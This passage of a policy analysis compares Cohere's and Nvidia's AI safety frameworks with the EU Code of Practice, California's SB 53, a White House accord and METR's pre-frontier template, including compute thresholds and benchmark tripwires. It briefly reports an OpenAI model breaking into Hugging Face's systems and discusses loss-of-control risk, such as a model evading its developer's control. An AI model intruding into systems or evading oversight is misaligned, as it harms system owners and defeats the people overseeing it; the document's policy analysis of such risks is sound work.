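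Hugging Face's point about cost was reasonable, since a small company can't easily run large trials. Its view of loss of control looks weaker in hindsight, because an OpenAI model later broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

The final text, which gave neither side what it wanted, has the same four compulsory risks as the third draft but gives discrimination and privacy a firmer place in the wider search for risks. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the two-tier list. That seems too generous, because a company can still drop discrimination after analysing it, which it can't do with CBRN. They also want the Commission to add discrimination to the Code's list in its review of the text, due by 2027.

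### Does the safety chapter apply to Cohere?

Cohere announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, but the safety chapter binds a signatory only if it has a model with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Releasing a model's weights under an open-source licence can exempt its developer from some of the Act's transparency duties, but not from the duties for systemic risk.

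Cohere doesn't appear to have published the amount of computing it used to train Command A+. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. From this one can work out how much text a model would need to reach the EU's line, and California's, which is ten times higher:

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Text needed for 10²⁵ operations | Text needed for 10²⁶ operations |
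|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+, if it uses all its parameters | 218 billion | 7.6 trillion tokens | 76 trillion tokens |
| Command A+, if it uses a tenth of them | 22 billion | 76 trillion tokens | 760 trillion tokens |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 30 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens |

For comparison, the Chinese company Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Ultra could therefore fall above or below the EU's threshold, and so could Command A+, depending on how many parameters it uses at once. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning and other later training, which would bring both models closer to the threshold.

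Cohere would have a good case for an exemption even for a model above the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Command A+ was well behind those models when it came out. The Seoul commitments use the same standard. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

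It is fairly likely, though not known, that Cohere has no model that falls under the chapter. If it ever does, its current framework will be inadequate, because it would need capability tiers for weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Cohere declined to set thresholds for dangerous abilities in February 2025 because it thought the research was immature. Signatories to the Code accept nearly the opposite principle, that precaution is particularly important where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

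Cohere would also have to change how it compares models. The Code has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must score at most trivially higher than the earlier one on tests of both general and dangerous capabilities. Cohere's no-regression rule would allow a big improvement in virology troubleshooting, but a model with that improvement would not qualify for the lighter procedure.

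The Code doesn't require a signatory to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. Command A+ is of little use to criminals for the same reason, so Cohere would probably be exempt from the security requirements. A developer with such a model must still assess the four compulsory risks.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have signed the Code. If Ultra or Nemotron 4 counted as a model with systemic risk, Nvidia would still have to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Its framework would be a poor basis for doing so because it has no capability thresholds and doesn't list loss of control as a hazard.

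According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released from 2 August 2025 must comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later. Command A+ and Ultra are both new enough to fall under those rules.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

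- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information already available in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. This exclusion is a version of the uplift test.

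Biased hiring is clearly outside the definition. It isn't one of the listed acts, lost wages are hard to count as property damage, and the losses build up over thousands of separate decisions. Some serious misuse is outside it too. If a criminal used a model to help plan and run a cyberattack but supervised each step, the second item on the list wouldn't apply, however large the damage. The attacks with cheap open models that British officials described in November 2026 might therefore fall outside SB 53, depending on how closely people supervised the tools.

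The law applies to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model must publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a new frontier model.

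| Test | Cohere | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Not published; very unlikely for Command A+ | Not confirmed; very unlikely for Ultra, unknown for Nemotron 4 |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Not confirmed | Yes, many times over |
| Must publish a framework | Probably not | Probably not yet |

Nvidia easily passes the revenue test, so its position depends on the computing test. Ultra would have needed about 300 trillion tokens of text, or an enormous amount of later training, to meet that test. Nemotron 4 could meet it, since reports describe a version with a trillion parameters. If that version used many of them at once, Nvidia might have to write the kind of thresholds it now lacks. Cohere's revenue matters much less, because Command A+ almost certainly fails the computing test.

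From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

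### Two ways to handle ordinary harms

The differences between the EU Code and SB 53 are clearest for the harms that Cohere and Nvidia chose:

| Harm | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Covered if the help is expert-level and the harm is large enough |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory if sophisticated and large-scale | Covered if the model acts without meaningful oversight and the harm is large enough |
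| Manipulation and disinformation | Compulsory if it targets large populations or powerful people | Not covered as such |
| Discrimination | Developers must consider it | Not covered |
| Child sexual abuse material | Developers must consider it | Not covered |
| Insecure code | Not named, but could be a risk to infrastructure | Not covered |

A business supplier that followed the EU's Code could cover both kinds of harm by setting a suitable limit for discrimination and keeping separate capability tiers for weapons. It couldn't write about discrimination in place of those tiers, as Cohere did. It also couldn't rely on Nvidia's formula alone, because each compulsory risk needs its own tiers.

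California leaves ordinary harms to other laws, such as those on discrimination and privacy. A good argument for this is that discrimination law applies to an employer whatever software it uses, whereas SB 53 applies only to a few very large models. If California had added biased hiring to SB 53, a résumé tool built on Command A+ would almost certainly still have been outside the law. Adding biased hiring to the EU Code would have the same problem, since a biased model doesn't have to be near the frontier to reject thousands of people.

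But California's approach depends on the other laws working. The applicants suing Workday have spent more than three years in court without a ruling on whether its software discriminated. Workday sells the hiring software itself, and holding the developer of an underlying model liable would probably be harder. A developer that tests for bias before release can prevent some of the harm that applicants would otherwise have to discover and prove. The EU's process at least makes the most advanced developers consider such testing.

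### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Cohere, signed an accord with President Trump. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

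The accord mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The summary accompanying *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists only one specific danger, unintended access to systems, which is closest to the EU's categories of cyber offence and loss of control. The summary doesn't mention weapons, discrimination or privacy. The accord may still cover those risks through the companies' own controls, depending on what each company asks its auditors to examine.

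In December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have also set January dates for board reviews.

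The accord may matter to Nvidia sooner than SB 53 because the accord's published deadlines don't depend on how much computing a model used. But Nvidia's framework sets no maximum residual score, so an auditor would have little to check releases against.

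## A template for developers whose models are behind the frontier

EU and Californian law probably don't require Cohere to write thresholds for weapons, and Cohere could reasonably object that a policy like OpenAI's costs too much for a company whose models trail the leaders. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft for developers in this position. A company that adopted it would start with a few cheap tests and do the expensive work only if its models did too well on them. METR explains in *Published company policies* that the draft is an illustration, not a recommendation.

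### How the template works

The draft covers help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and automated AI research that moves faster than safety work. Companies can add other dangers. A company treats its models as safe from catastrophic risk as long as they meet all of these conditions:

- General capability: the model scores below set limits on broad tests of knowledge, maths and programming. In METR's example, the limits are a little below the best scores of early 2024.
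- Pre-hazard: the model scores well below human experts and leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests of skills related to the dangers.
- Training data: the company hasn't specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

This "pre-frontier" stage ends when the model's score reaches any one of the limits. Until then, the company publishes the model's scores with each release and discusses them with an outside auditor every three to six months. It also forecasts how much more computing power would push its models over a limit, so that it has time to prepare.

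METR leaves the limits blank but provides reference scores to help developers choose them. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. On BioLP-bench, which tests whether a model can correct mistakes in biology protocols, experts averaged 38.4%, o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o 20%. A cautious company might set its limits at, say, 45% on ProtocolQA and 15% on BioLP-bench.

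When a model crosses a limit, the company must test it more closely to find out whether it is dangerous, under what METR calls Frontier Measures. Testers look for tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could do, and check whether the model still fails them after a serious attempt to make it succeed. If they can't rule out the dangerous ability, the company must add safeguards, and if necessary halt development and deployment until they are in place.

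### Command A+ and Nemotron 3 Ultra

Cohere's Command A+ and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both came out in mid-2026. The table compares their scores with some of METR's reference scores. "Missing" means the developer's headline results don't include the score.

| Test | Reference score | Command A+ | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.7%, GPT-4o | Missing | 89.1%, before post-training |
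| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 39.0%, GPT-4o | Missing | Missing |
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.6%, GPT-4o | Missing | Missing |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 91.0%, GPT-4o | Missing | Missing |
| ProtocolQA | 57.4%, GPT-4o | Missing | Missing |
| BioLP-bench | 20%, GPT-4o | Missing | Missing |
| eyeballvul (finding security flaws in code) | 14.1%, Claude 3 Opus | Missing | Missing |
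| LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems) | 48.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Missing | 89.0%, on a different set of problems |

Ultra's MMLU score alone makes it fail the general capability condition. It also fails the pre-hazard condition, for which METR gives LiveCodeBench as an example of an easy-to-run test for automated AI research. Nvidia reports a LiveCodeBench score of 89.0% for Ultra, and Vals AI's *NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra evaluated across our benchmark suite* (2026) reports a similar 85.98%. The reference score comes from problems published in the spring of 2024, but different problems are unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

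Command A+ has no published score on any of the eight tests. Cohere ran it on LiveCodeBench, but only to measure how fast it produces text. Its other results still make it very likely that it fails the general capability condition. According to VentureBeat, it scored 90% on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. AIME problems are harder than most MATH problems, so Command A+ would almost certainly beat GPT-4o's MATH score of 76.6%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it weaker than similar models in science, with about 76% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. That is a reason to expect weaker results in biology, but it can't replace a score on ProtocolQA.

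Both models seem to meet the training data condition, since their developers present them as general-purpose models for business. With early 2024 as the reference point, it is probably the only condition either model still meets in full. Both companies would have to begin the fuller evaluations, even though Nvidia says it isn't developing frontier models.

The template would therefore apply to Nvidia sooner than the EU's computing threshold would. Nvidia pretrained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. That is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold, although later training would add to the total. Command A+ uses 25 billion parameters at a time, so it would need to train on about 67 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

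METR's template is ambiguous about biology models such as Nvidia's CodonFM 5B, an open model for designing therapies that was announced on 1 December 2026. A model built for biology clearly fails the training data condition. One passage applies that condition to "our models", so a single biology model would move the whole company to Frontier Measures. Another has the company check only its "most advanced models", which might leave out a small specialised one. The sensible reading is that each biology model needs its own evaluation, whatever stage the company's language models have reached. METR also warns that such tools may need tests and safeguards that the template doesn't include.

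### Blank limits and old tests

A company that fills in its own limits can set them too high, and the temptation is strong because a higher limit postpones the expensive stage.

Amazon's results, which include the biology scores that Cohere and Nvidia lack, show how much the choice matters. Nova Premier scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 23% on BioLP-bench. With limits just below GPT-4o's scores, it would have passed the first test and failed the second, and Amazon would have moved to the fuller stage. With limits just below the expert scores, it would have passed both. (Amazon may have scored the tests differently from METR's sources, so this is a rough comparison.)

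A test's format also affects its scores. METR specifies multiple-choice questions for ProtocolQA, but OpenAI appears to use an open-ended version. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on that version, well below GPT-4o's multiple-choice score, although Astra is far more capable. A company with a 50% limit could get almost any model under it by removing the answer choices.

Publishing the limits, the exact test format and the reasons for both would make this kind of manoeuvre easier to spot. An outside auditor could also object, but under the template it mainly receives information at this stage and has no veto.

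Some of the example tests are dated. On MMLU, the reference scores run from 85.7% for GPT-4o to 91.8% for o1, which leaves little room to separate a 2024 model from a 2026 one. Such a test can still work as a tripwire, which only has to show that a model has passed a certain point. Leaked test questions are also a smaller problem than usual for a tripwire, because they raise scores and so cause false alarms rather than false reassurance. But developers have largely moved on to harder tests, which is why so much of the table is empty.

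A worse problem is that the cheap tests can measure the wrong skill. Ultra does very well on LiveCodeBench, but in Amazon's comparison it scored only 3.7% on DeepSWE, another coding test. Solving short contest problems evidently doesn't show that a model can do large software projects, let alone automate AI research. METR suggests RE-Bench and MLE-bench Lite as alternatives, which are closer to real research work.

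METR's two example weapons tests are both about biology, so neither would reveal a strength in radiological weapons like the one Amazon found in Nova 2.0 Lite. A company would need to add tests for chemistry and radiology.

### Should the reference point move?

Almost any competitive language model released in 2026 would exceed limits fixed at early 2024 levels. A company might conclude that the template is out of date and move the reference point to, say, a year behind the current leaders.

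A moving reference point would defeat the purpose. OpenAI treated Astra as High for biology in September 2026. A company that always stays exactly 12 months behind the frontier could release an equally capable model in September 2027, still call it pre-frontier, and never test whether it helps novices make weapons.

The best argument for a moving reference point, and the one that supports Cohere's position on cyberattacks, is that attackers can choose a better model. But a company can still test its model before making that argument.

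A limit fixed at a level of danger makes more sense, provided that the company revises it as the evidence changes. The models of early 2024 were a cautious choice of limit, since studies had found little sign that they helped people plan biological attacks. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices only modest practical help, so a company could argue for raising its general limit towards the level of those models. However, the trial provides no evidence about cyberattacks.

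The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous for cyberattacks may rise as defenders improve. METR allows for this in the fuller stage, where the company considers whether a model's potential for harm is out of proportion to society's existing defences. Better defences do less against a pathogen, or at least work more slowly, so it would be reasonable to revise the cyber limits more often than the biological ones.

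### The cost of the second stage

The first stage requires only a few benchmarks. In the second stage, the company repeats its dangerous-capability evaluations at least every six months and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective computing power as the last one it evaluated. An outside organisation reviews the results. Before training a leading model further, the company must show a third party that the next version won't cross a danger threshold without the necessary safeguards. There is also a yearly audit.

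This is a big jump for a company like Cohere, and METR doesn't provide an intermediate stage. It does offer a shortcut, comparing a model's general capabilities with those of another model that somebody has already evaluated. Cohere could compare Command A+ with Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has tested, and then run a few biology and security tests to check for unusual strengths.

A company that catches up with the leaders would need more than this template. METR cautions that its Frontier Measures may not be adequate for developers of the most advanced models. It has a separate draft for them, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice.

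Open weights cause problems at both stages. The training data condition covers only what the developer does, but anyone who downloads a model can train it further on biological data. Developers also can't recall released models, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, so halting deployment would achieve very little if Cohere discovered after a release that a model had crossed a limit.

The second stage also includes protecting a dangerous model's weights from theft, which is impossible once the developer has published them. So in practice, a model that reached METR's threshold for chemical or biological weapons couldn't have open weights. Companies that plan an open release should finish the tests beforehand and set their limits lower, to allow for capabilities that other people might add through further training.

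### Keeping the work on ordinary harms

Cohere could adopt the template and keep everything in its current framework, including its ratings for discrimination, insecure code and abuse material, and its rule against regressions. It would add a separate check for dangerous abilities, in which a higher score is a warning sign. A new model would have to meet the existing requirements and pass the new check before release. Nvidia could likewise keep its formula for lesser hazards but stop using it for weapons and cyberattacks.

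Scale AI's work on Nvidia's smaller models suggests that developers can test for catastrophic risks and ordinary product harms together at little cost. Scale AI tested for dangerous misuse, profiling, wasted output and overreliance, and reported a separate result for each. Training Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline more profiling requests cost about $186 in computing. The effect carried over to tenant screening and enforcement, where Bolt declined 54% of profiling requests even though the training data didn't cover those areas.

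The results have to stay separate for another reason. Scale AI's safety training made Nemotron 3.5 Lightning less likely to help with dangerous requests but didn't reduce its accuracy on graduate-level science questions. A company shouldn't use an improvement like this to argue that a model has fallen back below a pre-hazard limit, especially if it publishes the weights.

A supplier could start its list of ordinary harms from the guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance lists 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The guidance also warns that compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance. A developer could easily miss this because benchmark scores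 would not show the loss of safeguards. Nvidia, for example, reports 87.9% on GPQA for a compressed version of Ultra and 87.0% for the full one. Cohere also offers compressed versions of Command A+, so it should repeat its bias and abuse tests on the files that customers download.

Cohere could publish those results next to its biology and cyber scores each time it releases a model. The company describes Command A+ as the last of the Command A family, so its next main language model would be a convenient place to start.
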